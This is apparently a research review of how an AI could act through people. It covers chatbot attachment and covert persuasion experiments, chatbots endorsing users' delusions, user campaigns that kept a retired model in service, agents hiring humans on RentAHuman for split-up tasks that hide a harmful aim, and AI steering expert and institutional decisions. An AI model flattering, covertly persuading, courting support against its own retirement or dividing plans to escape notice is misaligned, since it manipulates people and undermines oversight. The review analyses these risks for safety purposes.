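| Feeling understood by it | 10.3 points | Fell for all versions, fastest for the warm ones |
| Sadness when conversations ended | 6.0 points | Rose for all versions, fastest for the warm ones |

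People enjoyed the warm versions less over time but were sadder to stop talking to them. Psychologists distinguish liking something from wanting it. In addiction, people can keep seeking something they no longer much enjoy.

The evidence for anything like addiction here is weak. Most of the rise in sadness came in the final week, when people were about to lose access, and many of us feel a little sad when a daily routine ends. Kirk and colleagues classed 23% of people as wanting the AI more while liking it less, but about a quarter would show that combination if both trends were random. The comparison between versions is more convincing. For every 23 people who had a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more person showed the pattern. When the warm version also came with emotional conversations, it was one more for every 11.

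*Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a review of 12 studies. The review concluded that people form meaningful bonds with chatbots and robots, but that the studies do not show true psychological attachment or a distinct addiction.

At the end of the month, people could choose to spend extra time saying goodbye to their AI. Of the daily users, 44% did so, compared with 28% in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to the AI only once. People are often polite to machines, so the 28% gives some idea of how many goodbyes were just good manners. The extra 16 percentage points could reflect a month of growing attachment, but the researchers did not randomly assign people to daily or one-time use, so the groups may have differed in other ways. The warm versions also did not get clearly more goodbyes than the cold ones,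 because the coldest version got a surprising number. Nearly 16% of the people who said goodbye to that version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2–3.5% for the others.

Reliance is the more useful result for an AI trying to influence someone. It included wanting to discuss problems with the AI and acting on its advice. The warm versions raised reliance by only 2.7 points on average. Talking about emotional matters instead of politics raised it by 8.6 points, and that gap grew over the month. The topic of conversation seems to have mattered more than the AI's warmth.

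People became most attached to a moderately warm version of the AI, while the warmest version put some people off. Kirk and colleagues estimate that the typical model released in 2025 was a little cooler than the version people became most attached to, and that models had been getting warmer since 2023. They found no benefit to people's emotional or social health from a month with a warm AI.

### Eight weeks of familiarity

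None of these studies involved asking people to act against their interests or change an important belief. Velez and colleagues did try to change a belief, using an assistant that people already knew. The hints about basic income moved opinion by 1 percentage point (plausibly anywhere from slightly negative to about 4 points), while an open conversation moved it by 21.

The researchers asked one question about basic income every week and found no sign that the effect grew over time, as it should have if trust made people steadily easier to persuade. People who trusted the assistant before the covert arguments began seemed to change their views more than those who didn't, but the difference could easily be due to chance. People whose earlier conversations had offered more openings for the subject heard more than twice as many arguments as those with the fewest openings, but were no more persuaded.

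A familiar assistant may still be able to persuade people covertly. In the four weeks when people were getting used to the assistant, the researchers ran a smaller test on attitudes to social media. They paid everyone to discuss social media with the assistant and secretly told some people's assistants to be positive about it instead of balanced. This moved attitudes about five times as much as the eight weeks of hints did, and about 60% of the effect remained three weeks later. The comparison is rough because the topics were different, but it fits the idea that hints fail largely because they are brief remarks in conversations about something else.

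The experiment also leaves out much of what might make a long relationship dangerous. The assistant was a work tool rather than a confidant, and people had used it for only a month before the arguments started. They knew they were in a study and might see persuasive material. The assistant was instructed to mention basic income only in passing, whereas a companion AI trying to persuade someone could raise a subject directly and say that the answer mattered to it. Someone who has confided in an AI for a year may also ask it whether to leave a job or report a colleague, which would give it a chance to influence them that the assistant in the experiment didn't have.

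The results therefore offer little reassurance to the family of one lonely person, or to the public when officials rely on an AI's advice.

### Delusions and dangerous acts

Some people have come to believe, over long conversations with a chatbot, that they have made a world-changing discovery or that enemies are watching them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the conversations of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The logs contain 391,562 messages, more than 20,000 per person on average. The researchers found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages, and 21.2% of the chatbots' messages misrepresented the chatbot as sentient. Many of the 19 came from a support group and others from news stories, so these figures describe severe cases and can't show how common they are.

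For *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated system to examine 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. Two of the four researchers are from Anthropic. Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had a severe potential to distort the user's view of reality. In some of these, Claude endorsed elaborate stories of persecution with words such as "CONFIRMED". The rates were higher in conversations about relationships and lifestyle.

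The system mostly measured what a conversation might do to someone, because researchers who see only the chat rarely learn what happened next. But they found some users who had adopted conspiracy theories that the AI supported, and had then acted on those beliefs. Others had sent personal messages that Claude wrote for them and regretted it, saying things such as "it wasn't me". We also can't tell from a rate per conversation how many people are affected, since one person may have hundreds of such conversations.

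In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so this would be roughly 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, because psychosis and mania are common enough to affect many users of any product that large.

The same problem makes it hard to prove what caused an individual case. A person who is becoming ill may talk to a chatbot all night because of the illness, and people had delusions about radios and televisions long before chatbots existed. Unlike a television, a chatbot can answer, and one that has learned to agree may supply new reasons for a belief that a friend would have questioned. Settling the question by experiment would require giving flattering chatbots to people at risk of psychosis, which would be unethical. Researchers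 can at least check chat logs to see whether the user or the chatbot raised an idea first, and whether the belief grew stronger after the chatbot agreed.

One of the clearest cases of a dangerous act involving a companion chatbot took place on Christmas Day 2021, when Jaswant Singh Chail, aged 19, entered the grounds of Windsor Castle with a loaded crossbow, intending to kill Queen Elizabeth II. He had exchanged thousands of messages with a companion on the app Replika, which responded encouragingly when he told it about his plan. Chail was mentally ill and seems to have had the aim before he began using the app, so the chatbot probably didn't give him the idea, but it may have made him more willing to carry it out. Nothing suggests that the chatbot had the Queen's death as a goal, and it would presumably have been just as encouraging about a harmless plan.

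This kind of flattery can do serious harm, but the user's existing fears and wishes shape that harm. Sharma and colleagues also found that users gave a thumbs-up to worrying conversations more often than to others, so a company that trains on those ratings may make the problem worse. In a sample of user-rated conversations, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers don't know why, but the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

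### Campaigns to keep a retired model

People sometimes act on behalf of an AI they are fond of. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed the older GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and some said they had lost a friend. Within days, the company restored GPT-4o for paying customers. It withdrew the model from ChatGPT again in February 2026, despite further protests.

The grief behind such protests seems real. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study that found that some users of AI companions grieve when an update changes the companion's personality.

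This is a mild case, since the protesters were only asking a company to keep selling something they liked. But they helped keep a model in service after its developer had decided to remove it, and a misaligned AI might want that kind of help.

There is no good evidence that GPT-4o tried to get users to campaign for it. Customers also campaigned for the return of the original Coca-Cola in 1985, which shows that a product can attract a campaign without organising it. Some users may have asked GPT-4o to help write their complaints, but the idea of complaining would still have been theirs. Stronger evidence would be logs in which the model brought up its own retirement without being asked, told users that it was afraid, or suggested whom to write to. The evidence would be stronger still if the model did this with many users who had shown no interest in the subject.

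The model's behaviour could still have contributed without any plan. GPT-4o was known as warm and agreeable, and in the study by Kirk and colleagues, a month with a warm AI made people somewhat more likely to believe that AI systems are really conscious. Someone who believes that has a moral reason to object when a company switches one off.

Companies may also end up selecting for models that users become attached to. If companies find it harder to retire the models that users love, those models will stay in service longer, and developers will have a commercial reason to copy their manner in new models. Over several generations, this could produce systems that people readily defend, even if none of those systems tried to gain their support.

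## Hiring people who do not know the purpose

A companion chatbot may need months to earn enough trust to influence someone, but a stranger offering $20 for a photograph of a shop front needs very little trust. The worker doesn't have to like the client or agree with its aims. The money is a reason to do the job, and if the job looks harmless, there is no obvious reason to refuse.

Someone who divides a harmful plan into tasks that each look harmless can pay workers instead of persuading them. A lawyer's commentary, JURIST's *A Website Puts Human Labor Up for Rent* (2026), gives the example of a client who wants to know another person's daily movements. Several workers each report one ordinary observation, and only the AI agent and its user see the observations together. No worker has followed anyone, so none has much reason to feel uneasy.

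Criminals and spies divided up work like this long before AI, but JURIST points out that software can write hundreds of small tasks in the time a person takes to write one email. These tasks are also hard to spot because honest work often looks much the same to the person doing it. A courier rarely knows why a sender wants a parcel delivered, so a client who gives no explanation does not stand out.

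### A website where AI agents can hire people

RentAHuman, a site that invites customers to "Give your AI a body", opened in February 2026. An AI agent can search the site's profiles, post a task and choose a worker. Humans can also post tasks. The site holds the payment until the client approves proof that the work is done.

The company claimed more than 500,000 registrations in its first month, according to heise online's *Rent a human*, and 776,000 by July, according to JURIST. In early December 2026 it advertised more than 787,000 profiles in over 100 countries. If it counted the same way each time, very few people joined after July. In *RentAHuman*, a page by its investor Y Combinator, the founder Alexander Liteplo claims monthly revenue of $20,000 within two weeks of launch. That is about 4 cents for each of the 500,000 users he also claims.

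There are far more workers than jobs. *Measuring Proof Burden in Public Bounty Listings* (YeckehZaare, 2026) counted 981 listings on RentAHuman and two rivals on 31 May, all but one of them on RentAHuman. Clients had already cancelled 531. Of the 779 genuine tasks, 676 were labelled as posted by a human and only 72 as posted by an agent or bot. Nobody outside the company can verify these labels.

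Liteplo himself says in *Hire a human* (Pérez Colomé, 2026) that most listings come from "humans who run or use agents". The newspaper report calls the site's success symbolic for now. It describes someone in Budapest who earned $70 for holding a sign that read "An AI hired me for this job", but the client was an artist trying out the site. In March, a bot offered $270 to a man who freed a lobster and filmed it. He complained that he had not received the money, and Futurism's *Liberation Day* notes that the process was not strictly automated. A WIRED reporter offered his services for $5 an hour, got no offers, and earned nothing in two days, according to The Decoder's *Journalist rents out his body to AI agents and earns nothing*.

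So the site works at least some of the time, but much of its reported use looks like publicity or experimentation. That doesn't limit what AI agents could do by hiring people. Krook (2026) points out in *The AI Criminal Mastermind* that an agent with a credit card or a login can also use ordinary freelance sites such as Fiverr and Upwork, where it could hide its jobs among far more real business.

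### What clients asked for

*Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (Mehta and Deshkumar, 2026) examined all 303 listings publicly visible on RentAHuman on 20 February 2026. Of these, 99 (32.7%) came through connections built for software rather than through the ordinary web page.

AI systems did not necessarily post a third of the listings. Mehta and Deshkumar stress that a person can use a programmatic channel directly, or supervise an AI agent that does. Software can also operate the ordinary web page and look like a person. The researchers found signs of automation, such as one account that posted 20 listings, typically 28 seconds apart. But a person with a simple script could do that, so it is weak evidence that an AI chose the tasks. Workers had even less evidence, because the site labelled 300 of the 303 clients "human", including every one that used a programmatic channel.

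The two researchers read the listings separately, settled their disagreements, and sorted the abusive ones into six classes.

| Class of abuse | Listings | Median pay per worker | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credential and account fraud | 8 | $13 | Opening email accounts in bulk |
| Identity impersonation | 4 | $60 an hour | Attending job interviews as someone else |
| Reconnaissance | 12 | $10 | Phoning an organisation and reporting its opening hours |
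| Social media manipulation | 5 | $1 | Following an account |
| Getting around login checks | 1 | $60 | Helping with one-time passcodes |
| Referral fraud | 5 | $4 | Joining a cryptocurrency exchange through a referral link |

The median price across all the listings, including harmless ones, was $25 per worker, leaving out two jokes priced at about a million dollars. The paper's summary gives this as the median price of such abuse, but most kinds of abuse cost less.

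Some of the labels are debatable. Seven of the twelve reconnaissance listings were requests to call a public library about its opening hours, which might have been just a programmer's test. The researchers also treated a request to bring a man a cold drink in Barcelona as relevant to security. They may have been too suspicious, but they probably could not have done better from the text alone. If a client has divided a plan well, the listing looks the same as one for an innocent errand.

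Mehta and Deshkumar also wrote seven simple screening rules, which looked for signs such as requests to open accounts, shared passwords, contact outside the site, and low pay for large numbers of workers. The rules flagged 52 listings (17.2%), and the researchers counted only one as a false alarm. That leaves 51 listings, but the six classes contain only 35, and they do not explain the difference.

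The rules would probably do worse on new listings, because the researchers wrote them after reading and labelling the same 303 listings they tested them on, and because a client who knew the rules could reword a request. The results are good evidence that the site was missing crude abuse in its first weeks, when some clients openly asked for accounts in bulk, but much weaker evidence that screening could catch a plan carefully split into separate tasks.

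### Older markets for the same work

People were selling this kind of help online years before AI agents could buy it. Mehta and Deshkumar cite work by Motoyama and colleagues, who found in 2011 that about 30% of jobs on Freelancer.com involved abuse such as opening fake accounts. That is a larger share than on RentAHuman, though the definitions of abuse may differ. Other sellers specialised in accounts, and Thomas and colleagues found that a group of these merchants had registered 10–20% of all the accounts that Twitter later flagged as spam.

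Websites use puzzles called CAPTCHAs to keep software out, but workers have long solved them for pay, at times for as little as $1 per thousand. In a 2023 test, GPT-4 got a hired worker to help with one.

RentAHuman costs more than these markets, but a client can use it to hire someone for almost anything a person can do, including going somewhere, rather than just solving CAPTCHAs. About half of the tasks in YeckehZaare's study required action in the physical world. A client also needs no criminal contacts, and the site handles the payment.

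### The law on innocent agents

Most serious crimes require both a criminal act and a guilty state of mind, such as an intention to cause harm. Suppose a poisoner pays a courier to deliver a poisoned cake, which kills the recipient. The delivery led to the death, but the courier did not know about the poison and would normally not be guilty. Lawyers call such a person an innocent agent, and the law treats the poisoner as the murderer.

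Krook, who writes mainly about English law, cites the old case of Saunders, who gave his wife a poisoned apple. She didn't know it was poisoned and gave it to their child, who died. The court convicted Saunders of murder, and his wife was not guilty.

Not knowing the purpose of a job does not always protect the person hired from criminal liability. To be guilty of helping with a crime, a person must know its essential facts, but not every detail. Someone who suspects the truth and deliberately avoids asking may also count as knowing it. Lawyers call this wilful ignorance. Some offences, known as strict liability offences, do not require a guilty mind at all.

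### When software does the hiring

Under the innocent-agent rule, the blame falls on whoever used the worker. If a user told an AI agent to arrange a crime, the user is guilty because they intended it. The case is harder if the user asked for something lawful and the AI found a criminal way to do it. Krook imagines a user who tells an agent to make lots of money and later discovers that it has hired people to set up a pyramid scheme. The user and the developer intended no crime, the workers may not have known about one, and the law does not recognise the AI as a person who can be guilty.

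Krook goes through five such scenarios with four parties in each, and finds that someone is clearly liable in only one of the 20 combinations. This count overstates the gap, because five of the 20 concern the AI itself, which no court could punish, and in many of the others the answer depends on what the person knew. Krook also rejects the idea of convicting AI systems, partly because a user could open a new session and commit the same crime again.

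That leaves three main candidates for liability.

**The operator**, the person or company that runs the agent, usually supplies its money and instructions. The *Acceptable Use Policy* of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an older marketplace for small online tasks, already makes account holders responsible for any automation they use. But the policy is only a contract and does not settle who is guilty of a crime. Operators could also be liable for negligence, but only for harm that a reasonable person would have foreseen. Krook suggests borrowing from the law on dangerous animals, which can make keepers liable for damage their animals do even if the keepers are not at fault. However, if an agent has never misbehaved, its operator may not know that it is dangerous.

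The developer knows more about what the model might do and can build in safeguards. A developer that foresaw a danger and did nothing might be negligent. It would have a better defence if the user had deliberately broken its safeguards, or if the harm came from several companies' agents working together.

Unlike any worker, the platform can see every task a client posts on it. JURIST warns that the platform's terms of service may disclaim responsibility for what agents post. A rule making platforms liable for everything would probably also drive out many honest small jobs, since platforms would have to investigate the purpose of each one.

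The operator seems the best place to start, because they chose to give the agent money and could have required approval before it hired anyone. But operators can hide their identity or disappear. Krook notes that the worker may then be the only person the police can find, which gives the police an incentive to blame the worker, who knew least. None of these rules would deter a misaligned AI directly. They would work only by giving people a reason to supervise it.

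### Where the plan breaks down

Workers had filled very few of the places on offer in February 2026. Mehta and Deshkumar put the share at 0.8%, though their count of 295 filled places out of 12,049 would make it 2.4%. Clients were mostly responsible for the empty places, since plenty of people applied. The typical listing had 29 applications, a request for bulk email accounts had 87, and the one about passcodes had 79, though some people may have applied without reading closely.

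Some clients may also have got tasks done without hiring anyone. One of the researchers applied for a job following an Instagram page, followed the page, and sent proof, but the client never accepted the application or paid. Workers who expect this will stop doing tasks before they are hired, and may eventually stop applying.

Suspicion does not reliably stop people from taking unexplained jobs. Pérez Colomé describes a listing that paid €9 for walking slowly in circles outside Porto's city hall for ten minutes and filming it. The client gave no reason, but someone still did it. Clumsy behaviour by the client puts people off more than a missing explanation does. When the WIRED reporter hesitated over a $110 flower delivery, an AI agent sent him ten messages in 24 hours, which he found off-putting.

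Payment records can help investigators identify a client, but mostly after the harm is done. A JURIST article reports that RentAHuman uses ordinary cards and bank transfers, and that the site refused to offer the writer tasks because he was in Iran. An investigator can ask a bank who owns a card, although a criminal may have stolen it. heise online reports that the site also accepted cryptocurrency wallets, which can be harder to connect to a person. The proof that clients demand can also expose the worker instead of the client. In YeckehZaare's study, 30.9% of the tasks asked workers to prove their identity, while the client could show only a display name.

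Skilled tasks are harder to disguise because a specialist is more likely than a courier to recognise what a job is for. A specialist may also have a licence or a reputation to lose. The client also has to judge the work from a distance, and a photograph can prove that someone visited a shop but is little use for checking whether a repair was done properly. Liteplo says most jobs on the site are basic for now because the company is concentrating on tasks anyone can do.

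Dividing a plan into tasks also gives it more ways to fail, because every task has to succeed. For illustration, if five independent tasks each have an 80% chance of success, all five will succeed only 33% of the time. Hiring three people for each task would raise that to 96%, but it would involve 15 people instead of five. If each person has a 2% chance of becoming suspicious and reporting the job, the chance of at least one report rises from about 10% to 26%. A report stops the plan only if whoever receives it can connect the errand with the others.

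## Steering institutions into harmful decisions

If an AI could influence one of a health ministry's decisions, the ministry would carry it out with its thousands of staff, its budget and its legal power to give orders. The AI wouldn't have to pay and instruct people itself, as it would if it hired strangers. Most of the people who carried out the decision would never have talked to the AI.

Most people who follow an institution's decisions would not need persuading. A nurse gives a vaccine because it is on the schedule, and parents accept it because the school requires it. This is usually sensible, since nobody has time to read the research behind every rule. But it means a mistake by a few people can affect millions. In May 2020, a small steering group paused part of a drug trial that was recruiting patients at more than 400 hospitals in 35 countries. The group was reacting to a paper whose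 data nobody could verify.

That affair did not involve AI. Like several of the older cases below, it is still useful because official checks fail in much the same way whether a person or a machine produced the bad material.

### References nobody looked up

Officials draw on research evidence, expert advice, public comments and instructions from politicians. Research evidence should be the easiest of these to check. In May 2025 the US government's "Make America Healthy Again" (MAHA) commission, led by the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., published a report on children's health with more than 500 references. A week later the news site NOTUS found that at least seven of the cited studies did not exist. The epidemiologist Katherine Keyes was listed as an author of a paper about teenage anxiety she had not written. Some web addresses in the references contained a marker that ChatGPT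 adds, so someone had probably used ChatGPT to prepare them.

The White House blamed formatting issues. The government replaced the references and kept the conclusions.

The invented studies may not have changed anyone's mind, because Kennedy had held similar views for years. The lack of checking is more worrying. Looking up a paper takes about a minute, yet a commission that included the heads of several departments released the report without anyone properly checking its references. A quick spot check would probably not have been enough, because with seven false references among 500, someone who looked up ten at random would have had only about a 13% chance of finding one.

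### Comments from people who did not write them

American agencies usually have to publish proposed rules and consider public comments on them. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike, and received more than 22 million comments. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies, which wanted the repeal, accounted for 8.5 million, many in the names of real people who had not agreed. A 19-year-old student who opposed the repeal submitted another 7.7 million under invented names.

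The commission repealed the rule by three votes to two, along party lines. The fake comments may not have affected the vote, since the commissioners' views were well known beforehand and the commission said it had weighed the comments' arguments rather than their number. But the fake comments did make it much harder to find out what the public thought.

Many of the 2017 fakes reused the same phrases, which helped researchers spot them. AI can word every comment differently. In 2019 Max Weiss, a Harvard student, submitted 1,001 comments written by GPT-2, an early language model, to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid health programme. His fakes made up more than half of all comments. People who tried to tell them from real comments did no better than chance. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them.

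In the best-documented recent case, the board of Southern California's air quality agency rejected a proposal in June 2025 to phase out gas-powered appliances. A Los Angeles Times investigation, republished by GovTech, found that more than 20,000 of the opposing comments had come through CiviClick, a company that advertises an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". A public affairs consultant took credit for the campaign. The vote was 7–5, according to Planning Magazine, so two members changing sides would have reversed it. An opinion piece on ArcaMax says the rules would have prevented 2,500 premature deaths and 10,000 new cases of asthma, though these figures come from someone arguing for the rules.

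The complaint in California is that people's names were used on comments without their consent. An email that a real person asked an AI to write would still be genuine in the ways that matter. Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026) reports calls to investigate whether software produced misleading comments in people's names. The executive director of the agency that received the comments got an email thanking him for his "opposition", according to QOSHE's *Does the public comment system have an AI problem?* (2026), which suggests that somebody had used his name too. CleanTechnica's *Advocates call for investigation into AI campaign that used residents identities* (2026) reports that campaigners accuse another campaign of using residents' identities without consent to lobby California air regulators.

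Nobody has shown that the comments decided the vote. Board members also heard from industry and from their own staff, and some may have opposed the rules all along. But a politician who faces re-election has reason to care how many people are angry, even if the law requires the agency to consider only their arguments.

### Pressure from above

Politicians can get an agency to act before the evidence is ready. In March 2020 a French team announced that 70% of COVID-19 patients who took hydroxychloroquine, a malaria drug, were free of the virus after six days, compared with 12.5% of those who did not. The study had 26 treated patients and 16 untreated ones. *Hydroxychloroquine and Coronavirus Disease 2019*, a review of the research on the drug, notes that the team left six of the treated patients out of its results, including one who had died and three who had gone into intensive care. The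 journal's reviewers reviewed the study in less than 24 hours, according to *Inaugural Lifestyle Medicine Editorial*.

Within days President Trump was calling the drug a "game changer". *COVID-19 therapeutics* (Singh and Ravinetto, 2020) describes how three governments responded, all in less than two weeks. The US Centers for Disease Control, under pressure from the administration, published dosing information based on anecdotes from unnamed sources. France's health minister, under pressure from the team behind the study, let hospitals use the drug. Italy offered to cover its cost for every COVID-19 patient.

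A fraudster with a copied voice might manage to give one urgent instruction, but could not imitate a president through weeks of public pressure. An AI that politicians consult every day would be better placed to exert sustained influence. Critch and Tsimerman imagine politicians who all but promise voters to act as a "rubber stamp" for their AI advisers. In their story the economy improves at first, so voters have a decent reason to approve. The voters are then like the bookkeeper who stops checking after a good year, but when the AI gives a bad answer, it affects a whole country.

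### The Surgisphere affair

On 22 May 2020 *The Lancet*, a leading medical journal, published a study of about 96,000 COVID-19 patients in 671 hospitals. It reported that patients who had taken hydroxychloroquine or the related drug chloroquine were more likely to die. The records came from Surgisphere, a small American company whose owner, Sapan Desai, was one of the study's four authors.

The next day, the World Health Organization (WHO) paused the hydroxychloroquine arm of its Solidarity trial. Its scientists did not think the paper had proved anything. In Health Policy Watch's *WHO Pauses Hydroxychloroquine Arm Of COVID-19 Clinical Trial*, the chief scientist, Soumya Swaminathan, says that studies of this kind can mislead however large they are, and that the WHO had decided to "err on the side of caution". She also says that national regulators were discussing the same paper. Britain's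 regulator had already stopped recruitment to the COPCOV trial, according to MORU, the tropical medicine unit that ran it, and France and other countries soon stopped trials as well.

The first critics assumed the data were real and looked for ordinary mistakes. They argued, reasonably on that assumption, that doctors had given the drug to the sickest patients, which would make even a harmless drug look deadly. On 28 May, 120 researchers wrote to the journal with concerns about the data as well as the analysis. Surgisphere then refused to give independent auditors the full records. On 4 June the other three authors retracted the paper because they could "no longer vouch for the veracity of the primary data sources" (quoted in Health Policy Watch's *The Lancet retracts hydroxychloroquine paper*). *The New England Journal of Medicine* retracted another Surgisphere study at the same time.

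The WHO had restarted its trial the day before, after an eleven-day pause. The pause probably did little harm, because hydroxychloroquine turned out not to work. If the drug had worked, the delay could have led to deaths.

Surgisphere's data were also used in a paper on ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug. The paper, posted online in April 2020 before peer review, reported that 0.7% of COVID-19 patients who took the drug had died, compared with 18.6% of those who did not. Peru's health ministry added ivermectin to its treatment guidelines that May, and a document supporting the decision cited the paper. *Ivermectin and the Integrity of Healthcare Evidence During COVID-19* links the drug's popularity to papers like this one.

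RECOVERY, a large trial of hydroxychloroquine and other treatments in British hospitals, handled the *Lancet* study much better. When Britain's regulator raised the study with RECOVERY, the trial's independent monitoring committee examined the results from the trial's own patients and within two days found no reason to stop. The trial continued, and by 5 June it had enough data to show that hydroxychloroquine did not save lives.

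### A hypothetical health mandate

Suppose a national health authority orders everyone over 60 to take a daily tablet against respiratory infections because false evidence suggests that it halves deaths. The tablet does no good and gives one person in a thousand a heart attack. If ten million people obey, 10,000 of them have heart attacks, and hardly any of those people ever saw the evidence. The false evidence might come from a criminal who stands to profit or from a misaligned AI that helps to run research. Either way, it has to get past a long series of people who could stop it.

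The researcher's co-authors are the first people who could catch the fabrication, because any of them who asked for the patient records would find that there were none. But co-authors on big projects tend to trust whoever supplied the data. Three of the *Lancet* paper's four authors put their names to it and were later unable to get the underlying records audited.

Journal reviewers normally see only the finished paper. They can catch careless fraud by looking for numbers that seem invented, and *Surgical publications* lists some of the signs, such as too many figures ending in 0 or 5. Settling the Surgisphere case meant asking the hospitals whether they had supplied any data, which reviewers have neither the time nor the standing to do. Once a paper is in print, much of its power to persuade comes from the journal's name. Masquelet (2025), in *Misconduct in science and medicine*, writes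 that readers assume anything in *The Lancet* is trustworthy. After the retraction, the journal began asking authors and reviewers for assurances about the data, but it still has to take their word.

Next, an advisory committee should compare the study with everything else known about the drug. This works badly if one research group has produced most of the evidence, and worse if its leader sits on the committee. Don Poldermans, a Dutch researcher, led trials in which drugs called beta blockers seemed to protect patients during surgery. He also chaired the group that wrote the 2009 European guidelines recommending them. His university dismissed him for research misconduct in 2011. In 2014, other researchers pooled the trials he had not led and found that starting beta blockers before surgery had raised the risk of death by about 27%.

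The regulator is probably the hardest to get past, because it can demand the full data from a trial and send inspectors to the hospitals, but in an emergency it may accept much less evidence. On 28 March 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised hydroxychloroquine for some hospital patients under a rule that requires only a reasonable belief that a drug may work. It withdrew the authorisation 79 days later, after the government had sent out 31 million tablets.

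A ministry has to decide whether to make the tablet compulsory, which should bring in lawyers, finance officials and perhaps parliament. These people can ask whether compulsion is justified, but few of them can judge a clinical trial. Ministries also sometimes move ahead of their own regulators. In May 2020 the British government looked for suppliers of 16 million hydroxychloroquine tablets, although its regulator had warned against using the drug outside trials. Officials were preparing to buy a treatment before anyone knew whether it worked, though that may have been a reasonable bet on a good trial result.

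Doctors can refuse to prescribe the tablet, and they see what happens to their patients, but no single doctor could notice the harm. If a doctor had 500 patients on it, the tablet would cause half a heart attack on average, alongside several that would have happened anyway. A doctor who doubted the tablet would also be defying the government, the regulator and a famous journal, and many of Hofling's nurses were ready to give an overdose on the word of just one stranger.

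A national system for monitoring side effects can pool millions of cases, and it works well for unusual illnesses. In 2021, doctors linked AstraZeneca's COVID-19 vaccine to a strange and very rare kind of blood clot within a few months. Common illnesses, such as heart attacks in people over 60, are much harder to link to a cause. The painkiller Vioxx stayed on sale until 2004, although a large trial in 2000 had found more heart attacks among its users than among people taking an older painkiller. The manufacturer argued that the older drug must be preventing heart attacks.

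A mandate would make the monitoring even harder. If nearly everyone over 60 takes the tablet, almost nobody is left to compare them with, and the few who refuse probably differ from the rest in other ways.

### Experts who rely on an AI

Experts now do much of this reading and checking with AI, so automation bias could weaken several of these stages at once. In 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues gave 27 radiologists 50 mammograms with suggested ratings that supposedly came from an AI. The radiologists' ratings were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right, but when it was wrong, the least experienced got only 20% right and the most experienced 46%.

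Training may not protect people from bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues, 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on using AI diagnosed written cases with advice from an AI. Doctors given advice with deliberate errors in half the cases scored 73%, while those given sound advice scored 85%. Requarth (2026) reports in *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* that warning people about a biased AI does not make them any better at avoiding its effects.

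The questions in those experiments had right answers, so someone could at least discover the mistake later, but officials often have to choose between two defensible options. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, which Anthropic published in October 2026, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested whether an AI can settle such choices for experts. Fifty analysts with experience in estimating cause and effect advised an imaginary farming cooperative. They used Anthropic's Claude Code to analyse whether a programme of advice to farmers had raised productivity enough to be worth expanding.

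On the way they faced four choices with no right answer, including whether to measure crops per hectare or per dollar spent and whether big farms should count for more than small ones. For each choice, and for the final recommendation, the researchers secretly tossed a coin to decide which side Claude would favour. Claude had instructions to argue honestly for that side, and to change its mind if the data clearly pointed the other way.

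Across the four choices, the analysts took Claude's side 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if Claude had no influence. Analysts who had already taken a side switched 60% of the time when Claude favoured the other, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German report on the study. That was 53 percentage points more often than when Claude agreed with them.

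Claude's side made less difference to the final recommendation. It moved the analysts by 17 points, which could be due to chance. But the earlier choices affected how the results looked. The researchers could predict 82% of the recommendations from the coin flips for those choices alone, compared with 61% by always guessing the more common recommendation. This was an exploratory analysis of 50 people, so the 82% may be too high, but it makes sense that whoever chooses the measurements has a lot of influence over the conclusion.

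The analysts' explanations hid most of this. When they justified their choices, 77% repeated Claude's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned Claude. More than half thought the recommendation was more their own than Claude's. Wright (2026) reports in *Expert Judgement Can Be Easily Hacked by AI, Anthropic Study Finds* that six guessed the study was about the influence of AI, but nobody suspected that Claude's opinions were random. A minister who asked these experts why they had chosen a method would have heard good reasons without learning where they came from.

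Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), the company's own summary, starts from the usual assumption that experts still make the important decisions. The results cast serious doubt on that assumption, but they don't show that the analysts were foolish, since going along with a competent assistant does no harm when two options are equally good. The analysts knew the statistics but not the farming, about a third had two years' experience or less, and the data were artificial. A specialist who has studied heart drugs for twenty years might push back more.

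Taking the AI away could also make the work worse. Serious flaws in method or code appeared in 55% of the analyses people did without AI and 6% of those done with it, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), a Chinese news report. The researchers did not randomly assign people to work without AI, so the real benefit may be smaller. Even so, a health ministry might reasonably accept some influence from an AI in return for far fewer serious flaws. But Turner (2026) points out in *AI advice and expert judgment* that every calculation in an analysis can be correct while its conclusion depends on choices the analyst hardly thought about.

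### When all the checks fail together

A mandate that needs many approvals seems safe. As an invented example, suppose each of six bodies has a 30% chance of accepting false evidence. If they judge it independently, the chance that all six accept it is 0.3^6, or about 0.07%.

Now suppose there is one chance in ten that all six take the same dataset on trust and never look behind it. Let c be that chance, m the chance that one body is fooled when it does its own checking, and k the number of bodies. The chance that the evidence gets through is

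c + (1 − c) × m^k.

With c = 10%, the answer is about 10.07%. Adding a seventh body reduces it to 10.02%. Adding more approvals barely helps once the remaining danger comes from something all the bodies share. Halving c would help far more than doubling the number of bodies.

In May 2020 the WHO and the authorities in Britain, France, Italy and Australia all reacted to the same paper. Although they were separate institutions, they did not check it independently, and each could see that the others were worried. The RECOVERY trial's committee was the exception because it had its own data.

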